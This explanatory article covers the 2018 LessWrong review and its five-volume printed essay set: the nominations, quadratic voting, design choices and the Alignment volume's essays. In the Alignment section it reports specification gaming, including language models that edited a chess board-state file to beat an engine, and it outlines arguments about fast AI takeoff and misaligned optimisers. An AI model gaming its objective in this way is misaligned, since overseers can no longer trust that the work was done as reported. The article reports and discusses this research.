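# "A Map that Reflects the Territory": the first printed collection of LessWrong essays

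## How the essays were chosen, November 2019 to January 2020

*A Map that Reflects the Territory* is a set of five pocket-sized books of essays from the internet forum LessWrong. The team that runs the forum published it in December 2020. The essays date from 2018, and forum members picked most of them by vote. The editors grouped them into volumes called Epistemology, Agency, Coordination, Curiosity and Alignment.

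LessWrong is a public forum and community blog about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded it in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. William Gasarch, in *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*, also counts the economist Robin Hanson as a founder. Members call their subject "rationality", roughly the habits of thought that help people reach true beliefs and good decisions in any field. Much of the writing is about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The site officially relaunched in 2018, and by the time of the vote a team of five ran it.

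### Why hold a review, and why print it

Readers of LessWrong vote posts up or down, and a post's running total is called its karma. In *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (2019), which announced a yearly review, the team said that karma and comments are fine as everyday rewards but nudge authors toward whatever is exciting or controversial that week. A rigorous post often draws few comments, because it leaves readers less to object to or because a good objection would take expertise that few of them have. People also tend to forget a post once it drops off the front page, even if it has proved useful.

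The LessWrong team proposed waiting a year before asking the community to judge posts. The announcement compared this to physics, where new results go into journals and the ones that hold up eventually go into textbooks. LessWrong had spent a couple of years building tools for the early stages of that process, such as brainstorming and half-formed ideas. For the later stages it had little beyond a "curated" section, and the team admitted that the bar for that section wasn't very high. The team also wanted to find out where the community stood on disputed posts, since a high score can mean "everyone agrees this is true" or merely "this is an exciting hypothesis".

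One reason to print a book was to encourage authors to clean up their work first, since a printed page is much harder to fix than a blog post. In a comment on Ben Pace's *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (2020), Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team said that a physical book "has a real finality to it" and so gives the review some stakes. The book was also meant for people who don't follow the site from day to day but would like to read the best of it.

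### Nominations, reviews and a late vote

Nominations ran from 20 November to 1 December 2019. Any user with at least 1,000 karma could put forward a post from 2018, with a note on how it had proved useful. A post needed two nominations to go further. The team had hoped for between 50 and 100 contenders and got 75.

December was set aside for written reviews. In *The Review Phase* (2019), Pace suggested several kinds: a report of what a post had changed in the reviewer's own life, an essay in the manner of a book review, or a check of one claim narrow enough for a reviewer to settle. Authors could revise their posts in response or withdraw them from consideration. Reviewing was meant to end on 31 December, with voting in the first week of January. The team then conceded that it had been "pretty silly" to expect much work from people travelling for the holidays, and moved both deadlines to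 13 January. Voting eventually opened around 8 January and closed on the 19th, and users kept writing reviews during the vote. That overlap seems to have helped, since the number of reviews rose from 72 when voting opened to 120 by the time the team published the results.

The team also set aside $2,000 in prizes for the top posts and up to $2,000 for the best reviews. *Please Critique Things for the Review!* describes the equal split as deliberate, because this stage was meant for criticism and the team wanted to pay for it. When the team announced the prizes a year later, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant got $200 each for "Embedded Agents", the post that won the vote, and Vanessa Kosoy got $300 for her reviews.

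Pace's *2018 Review: Voting Results!* (2020) reports that users made 207 nominations and 39 people wrote the 120 reviews. Of the 430 users with enough karma to vote, 59 did, or about 14%. Posts about AI made up 20 of the 75 on the ballot and took four of the top six places.

### Quadratic voting

The original plan was for voters to rate each post from 1 to 10. In December 2019 Pace, in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, proposed something more elaborate. Each voter gets 500 points to spend on votes. The first vote for a post costs 1 point, the second costs 2 more, the third 3 more, and so on, so the total price of *n* votes on one post is

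1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Votes against a post use as many points as votes for it. In Pace's example, a voter gives three posts 5, 8 and 1 votes, which use 15, 36 and 1 points. That totals 52 points and leaves 448. A voter who cares about only one post can give it 31 votes, using 496 points. Spreading 495 points evenly over nine posts would give each one 10 votes, or 90 votes in all.

If every vote cost the same, a voter would do best to put the whole budget on one favourite, and the organisers would learn nothing about second choices. When each vote costs more than the last, a voter keeps buying until the next one costs more than it seems worth. Since the *n*th vote costs *n*, someone who stops at 8 votes on one post and 4 on another has in effect said that the first matters about twice as much. A commenter under Pace's proposal explained why the total cost should grow quadratically.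 If it grew with the cube of the votes, the number of votes would track the square root of how much the voter cared, and somebody would have to square it to recover the strength of the preference.

Few people want to assign quadratic votes to 75 posts from scratch, so voters first sorted the posts into buckets labelled No, Neutral, Good, Important and Crucial. The software converted the buckets into a rough set of quadratic votes, which voters could then adjust by hand.

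Jameson Quinn, a voting theorist whose own primer on the subject was among the nominated posts, at first put even odds on the quadratic voting scheme being a bad idea. The mathematics that makes quadratic voting optimal assumes that each voter strategises alone. Quinn argued that in practice people mostly vote strategically when there are factions, which coordinate, and that quadratic voting handles coordination no better than other methods and possibly worse. But Quinn found it harder than expected to devise something better, and LessWrong began to look like "nearly the ideal use case" because its voters were engaged, nerdy and broadly shared the same values. Another commenter worried that shrewd voters would not waste points on posts already certain to make the book, so the vote would understate support for the strongest posts.

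One voter spent 465 of the 500 points on 30 votes against a single post, "Realism about Rationality". (This confirms the pricing rule, since 30 × 31 / 2 is 465. The team kept the rule in later years, and *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) lists 1 point for a vote of 1, 10 points for a vote of 4 and 45 for a vote of 9.) A commenter wondered whether it was an accident, with the voter clicking No on one post, ignoring the rest, and the software inflating that one click to fill the budget. But the team had foreseen this case and capped the conversion so that a lone No could never become more than 6 votes against, so the voter must have entered the 30 on purpose.

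### How far to trust the ranking

Between 10 and 20 people voted on most posts, with a median of 17. Pace estimated that two or three people with moderate views, or one with very strong views, could change a post's score by 10 to 15, which would move it about 10 places. "Realism about Rationality", which did not make the set, received 30 votes against it. By Pace's estimate, that many would lower a post by 20 places or more, at least in the crowded middle of the ranking. Pace thought the very top of the ranking was reliable and the rest was accurate to within about 10 places, and advised against agonising over whether a post came 42nd or 43rd.

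The team also made two technical mistakes. For the first half of the voting period the ballot listed posts in a fixed order, from fewest nominations to most, and 15–30% more people voted on the posts near the start of the list. A user, gjm, spotted the problem, and the team began shuffling the list.

The second mistake was that each negative vote was treated as one unit smaller than it was when calculating how many points it used. The formula above makes this error with negative numbers: for −5 it gives 10 instead of 15. As a result, eighteen voters had exceeded their point limit, and the team reduced each of their negative votes by one unit. A few posts moved by one place, and fewer moved by two or three.

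The team threw out one ballot, on which the voter had used 10,000 points. The limit was 500, but the page only turned the total red when a voter went over it. Scaling the ballot down to 500 would have reduced most of its votes to zero, and the team could not tell what the voter would have wanted. Pace said the team made the decision without knowing who had cast the ballot or which posts it affected.

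Commenters then found a quirk in the voting system, though not a bug. Only relative scores matter, so a voter can lower every vote by one, including the neutral ones, without changing the outcome, and sometimes save points. On the ballot with nine posts at 10 votes each, lowering those to 9 and putting −1 on the other 66 posts reduces the total from 495 to 471 points. With the free negative votes, it would have fallen to 405. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed in time, since the average vote was well above zero. One voter who did notice, and who had a post on the ballot, admitted subtracting 2 from every vote.

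The results of the vote differed somewhat from the karma scores. A reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its score in the vote, which is weak for two measures that come from overlapping groups of people, some of whom will have upvoted a post in 2018 and then voted for it again. The relationship looked roughly linear up to about 150 karma and was less clear above that. This might mean that very popular posts gather upvotes because they are popular, or it might equally be an artefact of the old karma system, which made everyone vote at full strength until June 2018. The clearest single example of the difference is "Arbital Postmortem", which did not feature in the review at all, although *Reviewing the Review* (2020), a retrospective by a member of the team, names it as the highest-karma post of 2018.

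The correlation rises to 0.425 without one outlier, a post called "Affordance Widths", which finished on −140. Few people thought that score had much to do with the text. At least one voter later confirmed that they had marked it down mainly because of its author, reasonably taking the question to be what belonged in a "Best of 2018" book. The retrospective treated this as a symptom of a broader problem, that the vote had felt more like ranking posts by prestige than by truth or usefulness. Its author thought the two had mostly coincided, and wanted to ask about them separately the next year.

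### The case against a book

The bluntest objection came from a user commenting on the results. Each post had 10 to 20 voters, and the user wrote, "I hope they are buying 50+ books each", because otherwise the project made no sense. The user also doubted that many more people would want the book than had voted, thought that voters hadn't understood the system, and suspected that the real motive was to be able to say that LessWrong had published a book.

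The replies were mixed in quality. One person asked why only voters would want to read the result, which seems a fair question, since voting took 1,000 karma and perhaps a couple of hours of work, and buying a book takes neither. A user who hadn't voted promised to buy a copy if the price was around $6–8. Someone else pointed out that a run of 100 copies would be cheap, and worth doing as a "cool in-group souvenir" even if it made no commercial sense. The objector answered that printing costs had never been the main issue. One team member reposted the original reasons for the review. Another conceded that the costs had been very high, and that it was "not obvious" it had all been worth it, since most of the benefits would come slowly and be hard to measure. Much later, somebody returned to the thread to report that the team had sold 1,000 copies.

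### From the ranking to the table of contents

From the start, the vote was meant only to advise the editors. The team first guessed that they would include 10 to 50 posts, and Pace's proposal narrowed that to 25 or 30, enough for a 350-page book. The finished set has 41 of the 44 top-ranked posts, plus a few extra pieces for context.

Pace explained the three omissions when a reader asked. All were excellent, he said, and he cut each of them mainly for space:

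- "2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", by a user called Larks, was almost long enough to fill another volume, and was tied to its year in a way that would date quickly.
- Katja Grace's "Will AI See Sudden Progress?" shared more than half its ideas with a post by Paul Christiano on the same question, which had ranked higher.
- Scott Alexander's "A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy" had nothing against it except the page count.

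Larks's survey was among the ten highest-ranked posts about AI, and Alexander's was in the top 15 of the rest, so neither was close to the cut-off. If the ranking was accurate to within about 10 places and the cut-off fell at 44th, a post that finished between the mid-thirties and the mid-fifties could have landed on either side.

It is less clear how many posts the 41 were chosen from. Pace's announcement of the set speaks of "over 2000 LessWrong posts reviewed", while *The LessWrong 2022 Review* puts the pool for 2018 at 1,500. Neither gives a method of counting. "Reviewed" overstates what happened, since users could have nominated any of those posts but only 75 reached the stage where people wrote reviews. More than half of those 75 then passed the vote, so most of the selecting had happened in November, when a post needed nominations from two people.

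## Editing, design and illustration, 2020

Ben Pace of the LessWrong team made the books with Jacob Lagerros, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. When Pace announced the set on 1 December 2020, he also credited his colleagues Oliver Habryka, Raymond Arnold, Ruby Bloom and Jim Babcock. He didn't give roles, but other sources give some idea of what everyone except Babcock did. In *LessWrong Books*, a launch notice on the site Product Hunt, Lagerros described working on every aspect of the set, "from design to typography to editing". Pace seems to have been in charge of the contents, since he explained the cuts to readers. Habryka told readers why the team wanted a book and what software it had used. The results of the *2018 Review* credit Arnold with pushing the team to hold a review that year and Bloom with working out how much the fixed ballot order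 had skewed the vote.

Some of the people who made the books also wrote essays in them. Pace wrote two, and Arnold wrote one and co-wrote another. This looks a bit awkward, but people couldn't vote on their own posts, and one of Pace's essays finished fifth in the vote.

### What went into the books

The essays chosen by vote make up most of the set. The editors added some of their online comment threads, some of the reviews from the previous winter, a few extra essays for context, and prefaces. In its blurb on the bookselling site AbeBooks, the publisher also mentions "shorter interludes" by other writers.

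Sources differ on the number of essays. Pace's announcement gives 41, but a reader noticed that the back cover gave 44. The published table of contents also has 44 entries: 10 in Epistemology, 5 in Agency, 10 in Coordination, 9 in Curiosity and 10 in Alignment. The 44 on the cover seems to be the number of posts that came through the vote. The preface, as Gasarch quotes it, uses the figure that way, without subtracting the three that Pace cut. The 44 entries in the table of contents are probably the remaining 41 posts plus three of the extra essays, so the two figures would match only by coincidence.

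Nobody on the team named the three extras. A reader who tried to link every entry to its online original got stuck on exactly three:

- "Do Birth Order Effects Exist?", which the reader couldn't find at all.
- Yudkowsky's "Challenges to Christiano's Iterated Amplification Proposal", which seemed to exist only on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation where Yudkowsky works.
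- Yudkowsky's "Response to FAQ on Iterated Amplification", which was originally a comment and not a post.

These may not be the extras, because the birth-order piece has three authors and looks like a merger of several posts, some of which may well have been on the ballot. The table of contents also combines some essays into single entries. It has one entry for Katja Grace on why inventions took so long and one for Yudkowsky on honesty, but Gasarch, who read the printed books, describes two essays on each topic.

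The makers also gave different numbers of authors. Lagerros's notice comes to 23, the AbeBooks blurb gives 24, and the table of contents lists 25 names. Six of them wrote or co-wrote 23 of the 44 entries, and Yudkowsky alone wrote seven.

Many authors had revised their posts during the review, and the editors then changed some of the titles. To make all nine titles in Curiosity questions, they changed "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated" to "Is There an Untrollable Mathematician?" Another post was titled "Paul's research agenda FAQ" during the vote, which would be unclear to readers who don't know who Paul is, and in print it is "FAQ about Iterated Amplification". Several people who post under pseudonyms appear under their own names in the books, including Patrick LaVictoire (orthonormal) and Andrew Critch (Academian), though Alkjash and Bucky kept their usernames.

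### Epistemology, Agency, Coordination and Curiosity

LessWrong introduces Epistemology as a book about how people come to know the world, and many of its essays are about how to argue well. In "Varieties of Argumentative Experience", Scott Alexander sorts disagreements into kinds, from point-scoring up to honest disputes that no single fact would settle. The essay includes a technique called the "double crux", in which two people look for a factual question whose answer would change one of their minds. In Gasarch's example, people arguing about gun control might agree to find out whether it makes crime go up or down. The volume also includes three essays from Alkjash's longer series on having ideas, which the editors placed second, sixth and ninth. Alkjash advises readers to "babble", producing plenty of half-formed ideas, and then to "prune" them. Alkjash says babies learn to speak in much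 the same way, starting with every sound that human languages use and dropping the ones they don't need.

Agency is about acting in the world and controlling the future. It has the fewest essays of any volume, and Gasarch couldn't find a coherent theme in it, though he liked several of the pieces. One is Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life". People who score well in reading tend to score well in writing, but the best reader is usually not the best writer. Alexander argues that definitions of happiness or morality are similar in that they agree about ordinary cases but disagree about extreme ones. In the essays on "meta-honesty", Yudkowsky accepts that a decent person may sometimes have to lie, for instance to Nazis hunting for Jews, but proposes that they should never lie about when they would lie.

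Coordination, Gasarch's favourite, is about groups. Four of its essays deal with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. Martin Sustrik's "Anti-social Punishment" describes experiments in which players choose between their own gain and the group's, and some pay to punish those who contributed most. Another essay by Sustrik collects real cases of communities that avoided ruining a shared resource. Zvi Mowshowitz explains when prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give useful forecasts. Insider trading is legal in such markets, but when people suspect it, fewer want to take the other side of a bet.

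The introduction to Curiosity gives everyday examples of its subject, such as getting lost in Wikipedia or dropping balls from different heights to time their fall. Alexander argues in the opening essay that science is slowing down. Grace asks why, if humans have been around for 50,000 years, they went without the wheel for the first 44,000. The volume also contains some of the AI material. "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?", by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, asks whether the simplest program that solves a problem could still contain something working towards a goal of its own. Gasarch found it too technical and thought it might have fitted better in Alignment. It may have been placed in Curiosity because its title is a question.

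### Size, paper and covers

Each book measures 4 by 6 inches, close to the European A6 format. Pace said the team chose this size because most people who tried test copies found that they actually read them. He didn't say how many people that was or which other sizes the team tried. Lagerros added that a small page feels inviting, while a large one can be overwhelming. The team also chose the cover material and paper weight so that a reader could hold a book open with one hand.

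Gasarch writes that a volume is a quarter of an inch thick and that the whole set has 720 pages. During the vote, the team had expected a single book of about 350 pages. Much of the difference must come from the smaller format, since its pages have less than half the area of a typical 6 by 9 inch page.

One commenter questioned the pocket format, arguing that a yearly selection is a book to keep on a shelf rather than take on a train. The commenter would have printed each annual collection as a single, larger volume, like an issue of a journal, and kept the pocket format for the best posts of all time. The team replied to another part of the comment but did not address this suggestion.

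Ben Pace notes in the announcement's picture captions that each volume has its own colour and that the Mississippi River flows across the five spines. A user who asked about the image in 2022 learned that the designers had made it by running Harold Fiske's map of the river's changing course through software that imitates watercolour. Another user explained how the image relates to the title. On LessWrong, the "map" is what a person believes and the "territory" is the world itself, and a map is meant to help people reason about something other than the map.

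The spines were the hardest part of the design. The team member who designed them recalled at least ten versions, all but the last "completely hideous". When one finally looked good, the final print deadline was about a week away, so the designer finalized it.

Another reader was surprised that the book had no page listing its fonts, so the team named them in the comments. The main text is in ET Bembo, which the team had admired in Edward Tufte's books on the design of charts and graphs. The sans-serif is Gill Sans, which LessWrong already used for comments.

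### From web page to printed page

LessWrong advertises "over 40 redesigned graphs". The designers first plotted the graphs from their data in ObservableHQ, an online tool for writing small charting programs, using the charting language Vega-Lite. They then exported the results to Adobe Illustrator and retouched them by hand. They edited other images and the covers in Photoshop, then laid out the pages in InDesign. One reader guessed that the team had used LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics. Habryka replied that they might one day master it well enough to typeset a whole book.

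Three years and three sets later, in the comments on *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, a member of the team listed from memory some of the problems with turning posts into printed pages. An image that looks fine on a screen may be too coarse to print, with unreadable lettering, and colours on paper don't match the ones in Photoshop. After someone redraws a diagram, the text next to it may describe features that the new version doesn't have. A formula may have to go in as a picture, with its letters matched to the size of the surrounding type. Taking a quarter of an inch off the margin saves paper, but then somebody has to check every page again for things that have moved. The team member put that at around 1,000 pages, more than the 2018 set contains, so the figure may come from one of the later sets.

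Hyperlinks are also awkward in print, because online authors use them in place of explanations and readers of a book can't click. Gasarch thought he had found an example in an essay by Yudkowsky that mentions "the standard Code of the Light". The phrase was in green, so Gasarch guessed that it had been a link to a definition, but he couldn't find one. Another LessWrong user eventually explained that Yudkowsky had probably made up the term for that essay and meant roughly how good and honest people behave.

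The team put a sample chapter online with the announcement, and one reader went over its graphs very closely. The reader liked the books, and especially the way the line on a graph of GDP ran on into the space beside the axis labels, but had four complaints:

- The axes gave powers of ten in computer notation, as in 1e6, where a printed book should have 10⁶.
- Negative exponents had a hyphen in front of them in place of a minus sign, which is longer and thinner and sits higher. The reader begged the team to change at least this, since nobody who has noticed it can stop seeing it.
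- On a graph of the IQ needed to destroy the world, the two axes didn't quite join, which left a tiny white notch in the corner.
- The zeros in the labels on the GDP graph were very slightly out of line, and the reader couldn't work out how that could even happen.

The lead designer of the graphs thanked the reader and didn't dispute any of the criticism. "I'm a beginner, I'm still learning," the designer wrote, adding that working fast had meant sacrifices and that there were worse flaws to find. The designer attributed the misaligned zeros to the move from Vega-Lite to Illustrator and didn't promise any corrections.

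A more embarrassing mistake was on the cover of Epistemology, where the title read "A Map that Reflects thet Territory" in the picture that accompanied the announcement. A reader pointed it out, and the team promised to fix it before printing. Someone else remembered a Russian edition of a Microsoft Press book that had "Itroducing" in huge type opposite the title page. Their theory was that covers and title pages take little work to prepare, so everyone involved gives them less attention than the body of the book, even though mistakes there are far more visible.

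### The missing year

The first title, "The LessWrong Review 2018", did badly when the team tried it out on people. Everyone assumed that the book had come out in 2018, and calling it the 2019 review would have made that worse. Because the year was so prominent, they also expected topical essays that would be stale by the end of 2020. They thought they ought to know what the LessWrong Review was before buying, and when the team mentioned a possible 2019 book, they felt they would have to read the 2018 one first. People had none of these problems when told simply that these were the best essays from LessWrong and that they could start anywhere, so the team dropped the year from the title.

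Ozzie Gooen, a LessWrong user, thought the book's abstract title was a mistake. Gooen wrote that in five years it would be hard to remember which elegant abstract title belonged to which year, and that people need the year to find an essay again or recommend it. Gooen suggested something like "The Best of LessWrong: 2018", and asked why a book of supposedly timeless essays should stick to a single year. The team member who replied didn't see why anyone would care in five years whether an essay dated from 2017 or 2018, and said the team had no better way to organise a review than by year.

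Howie Lempel, another commenter, objected that the cover was misleading, though not deliberately, because it gave no hint that the books contain only the best of one year. Someone who picks up a LessWrong book called "Epistemology" will reasonably take it for the best writing on the subject that the site has ever published, which is a higher bar. One team member replied that nobody felt cheated when *The Elephant in the Brain*, by Robin Hanson and Kevin Simler, came out about a year and a half after they had finished it. A second team member pointed out that Lempel's concern was missing older posts, not delay, since the buyer he had in mind would expect posts from, say, 2014 and wouldn't find them.

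The team also had practical reasons for leaving the year off the front. With five books to a set, each cover could be only about a fifth as complex as a normal one, and attempts to fit the year in had failed. The team did not want to announce a series before it knew whether there would be more than two books. The first sentence on the back cover does mention 2018. A reader suggested adding the year in small type at the foot of the spine, and the team had planned something similar before the spine became so difficult to design.

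Another commenter pointed out that anthologies such as *Year's Best Science Writing* put the year or edition number on the cover, and that readers understand what it means. One team member agreed with the critics, writing, "I totally agree with you, but I lost that argument."

The team had evidence about what people would make of the title before buying, because it had asked some, but it never said how many. The trials couldn't show how well the title would work for somebody looking at a shelf of these sets years later, which was Gooen's worry. They don't answer Lempel's objection either, since the description that was received so well, "the best essays on LessWrong", is the impression Lempel thought was wrong. LessWrong's library page has since put the year back, listing the set as "A Map That Reflects the Territory (Best of 2018)".

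## What the Alignment volume contains

The editors ordered the essays in the Alignment volume to help newcomers. Ben Pace wrote in the announcement that it starts with questions about AI progress and risk, to show why the subject matters, before moving on to open problems. He also warned that it would be tough reading for anyone who hadn't followed the discussion. According to its introduction on LessWrong, the volume belongs in a set about rationality because the laws of reasoning apply to artificial agents much as they do to people, and because LessWrong users reached many of their best insights about rationality while working on alignment.

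The volume includes "Embedded Agents", which came first in the *2018 Review* vote, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which came second, and "Takeoff Speeds", which came fourth. Rohin Shah's essay on coherence arguments also finished in the top 15, and Scott Garrabrant's "Robustness to Scale" tied for fifteenth with Jameson Quinn's primer on voting theory.

Several AI posts went into other volumes. Abram Demski's "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation", which came sixth in the vote, is in Epistemology. Curiosity contains Demski's "Is There an Untrollable Mathematician?", the only post on the ballot that nobody voted against, and Paul Christiano's "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?". Christiano's post ranked much higher, in the top ten overall, when the team counted only the votes of users of the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research.

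### Growth and takeoff

Christiano opens the volume with "Hyperbolic Growth". Something that grows exponentially has a constant growth rate, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises as the thing gets bigger. A simple case is

dx/dt = x², with x = 1 at t = 0.

The solution is x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so x doubles infinitely many times before t = 1 and diverges there. With ordinary exponential growth (dx/dt = x) from the same starting point, x reaches only about 2.7 at t = 1.

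No economy can become infinite, so the equation has to fail at some point before t = 1, but it still matters whether it fits the past. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the claim the equation expresses, which the economist Michael Kremer made in 1993: from the start of farming until the 20th century, the economic growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. People who worry about the long-term future often cite this claim as a reason to expect further acceleration. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, draws the less one-sided lesson that a system that grows faster as it gets bigger is unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

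"Takeoff Speeds" is about how suddenly AI might cause such an acceleration. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But people rarely say exactly what has to happen during that time. Christiano suggests measuring world output and calling a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the intervals could overlap, the condition would always be met, since any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

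Even this "slow" growth is much faster than today's. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. One commenter thought the name misleading because it suggests people would have decades to adapt. Christiano expected the process to take only a few years.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the short post that people voted on, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds a very powerful AI. His main argument is that somebody will build a slightly worse one first, and if it is nearly as useful, it will already have transformed the economy. A slow takeoff therefore means that AI has large effects sooner.

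The longer essay goes through the arguments for a fast takeoff. One is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimps for being good at technology, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful. He argues that the qualities engineers aim for usually improve steadily.

Another argument is that AI may be missing one crucial insight, or may have to cross some threshold before it can learn anything at all. Christiano thinks single insights have rarely mattered that much in the history of technology. He also argues that if crossing such a threshold were so valuable, developers would give up speed or spend more money to cross it early, with a system still weak in other ways.

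People also expect a sudden jump once AI can improve itself. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Another objection is that companies take years to adopt new technology, so weak AI won't have time to affect output. He replies that better AI will be quicker to adopt, and that the adoption time for intermediate systems will fall in between.

Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in 2021 and was not persuaded. He thought Christiano kept assuming that steady progress in technology produces steady effects. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each round of fission sets off the next, so raising the multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows. Yudkowsky also thought regulation would hold back the economic effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves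 little time when approval causes most of the delay. He expected output to grow at its normal rate until a powerful AI killed everyone.

The vaccine example is a good objection to Christiano's measure, since capabilities could improve gradually for years without showing up in world output. It is weaker evidence that the capabilities themselves will jump. Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed less than the argument suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

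World output has not come close to doubling in four years. Among forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, some now think the takeoff will be fast by Christiano's definition, because weaker systems won't have been widely used for long enough to double the economy first.

Readers in the 2018 Review disagreed about the essay. One said its arguments were among the most important conceptual progress in AI safety in years. Another thought it sound and valuable but didn't want it in the book, because it came from the middle of a conversation and would confuse people who hadn't read the rest. A third said they were really nominating a graph that Raymond Arnold had drawn in the comments. One commenter came away less convinced that takeoff would be gradual, because they had expected Christiano to have better arguments.

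### Hitting the target

*Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list by DeepMind safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, appears between Christiano's two essays. It collects cases in which an AI met its stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. The behaviour has to be clearly a hack, not just a poor solution. In one example, researchers trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned simulation of a video game. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and put out fireballs that had begun to form. These movements exploited errors in the simulation, so they wouldn't help in the real game.

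The list had about 30 examples when Krakovna posted it in April 2018, and readers had sent in 20 more by the time of the review. Krakovna was surprised by how much influence it had for so little work. She gave most of the credit to the people who had found the examples, and thought it helped that the list was fun to read. Pace valued it as a quick "proof of concept" when explaining safety problems.

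Recent models do this too. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat a strong chess program. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the board position.

In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky argues that fixing each hack as it turns up won't be enough. He uses a fictional dialogue set in a world with rockets but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Alfonso thinks engineers can reach the Moon by building better craft and correcting their mistakes. Beth replies that nobody knows where to point the rocket, and that they first need to understand how things move in space. Her group studies cannonballs that would circle the Earth for ever, not as a way to travel but as a simple case in which to learn the principles. Their research stands for the abstract mathematics done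 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI had already used the analogy in an ordinary essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. It compares safety engineering to launching a rocket safely, choosing an AI's goals to choosing a landing site, and alignment to getting the rocket to that site. This helps to explain why MIRI regards alignment as a separate problem, since people with a reliable rocket and a good map of the Moon might still not know how to steer.

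In the longest review of the dialogue, the reviewer praised the analogy but thought it left out the most important fact about AI. If a rocket misses the Moon, people can learn from the failure and launch another, which makes Alfonso's approach look sensible. MIRI's case depends on the claim that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to try again, and the dialogue contains no argument for that. A defender replied that the dialogue was meant only to explain what MIRI believes, not to show that AI resembles the rocket problem. That seems right, but it also means the dialogue gives sceptics of MIRI little reason to change their minds. Another reader got tired of Beth being right after six or seven paragraphs.

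### Agents inside the world

"Embedded Agents", by Demski and Garrabrant, sets out the mathematics that MIRI thought was missing. It uses hand-drawn pictures to compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons and can hold a model of the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Most theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei. Emmy is a robot in the real world, made of the same stuff as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulties facing an agent like Emmy into four closely connected problems.

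The first is decision theory. Alexei can work out what would happen if he pressed each button. Emmy's choice is a physical event, and if she understood her own program well enough to predict that choice, it would be unclear what "if I had done something else" meant. Researchers illustrate this with an agent choosing between $5 and $10. Suppose the agent proves that it will take the $5. Then "I take the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies anything, including that the $10 is worthless. A badly designed agent could take the $5 for that reason.

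Emmy also needs a model of the world, which raises the problem of embedded world-models. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete description of it, and that description would also have to include her. The standard theory of learning from evidence assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true one, but Emmy's can't, at least not in full detail.

Robust delegation is the problem of handing work to a successor. Emmy can improve herself or build a smarter robot, but then she has to make sure the successor keeps to her goals even though she can't predict everything it will do. People building an AI smarter than themselves would face the same problem.

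Finally, Emmy has parts, and some of them may pursue goals of their own, a problem Demski and Garrabrant call subsystem alignment. A search process inside an AI might find a useful component that is itself an optimiser working towards a different goal. "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?" addresses the same worry.

A reviewer called the essay the friendliest existing explanation of MIRI's research programme. The essay explains why the four problems are hard more clearly than why they need solving before anyone builds an advanced AI. Later in the volume, Christiano says he doubts they need solving first. Working on decision theory and similar subjects looked to him "like procrastinating on the key difficulties".

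### The argument over iterated amplification

Christiano's own proposal takes up the next three entries. Alex Zhu's "FAQ about Iterated Amplification" explains the plan, which starts with a human, H, and a simple AI, A₀. In the amplification step, H tackles hard questions by splitting them up and giving the pieces to many copies of A₀. The combination is slow but can do more than either could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI, A₁, to give the same answers quickly. H then works with copies of A₁, and so on:

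Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ)).

If the first AI is aligned and neither step spoils that, every later one should be aligned too. The AI needs to be "corrigible", which means that it helps people notice and correct its mistakes, but it doesn't need a perfect understanding of human values. Christiano hopes that a mostly corrigible AI would help remove its own remaining faults.

In "Challenges to Christiano's Iterated Amplification Proposal", Yudkowsky doubts both steps. He objects to amplification because a group of well-meaning agents can do things that none of them understands. He imagines agents who each live for one day and can learn algebra in that time. Enough of them passing notes might carry out advanced calculus, but only by following rules mechanically. If none of them knows what the calculation is for, their good intentions can't guide it.

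Christiano replies within the text that he isn't assuming a system made of aligned parts is aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, so he wants to start with weak agents that don't perform those kinds, combine the agents without introducing them, and repeat. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far people can break thinking into small pieces, and suggests testing that with experiments.

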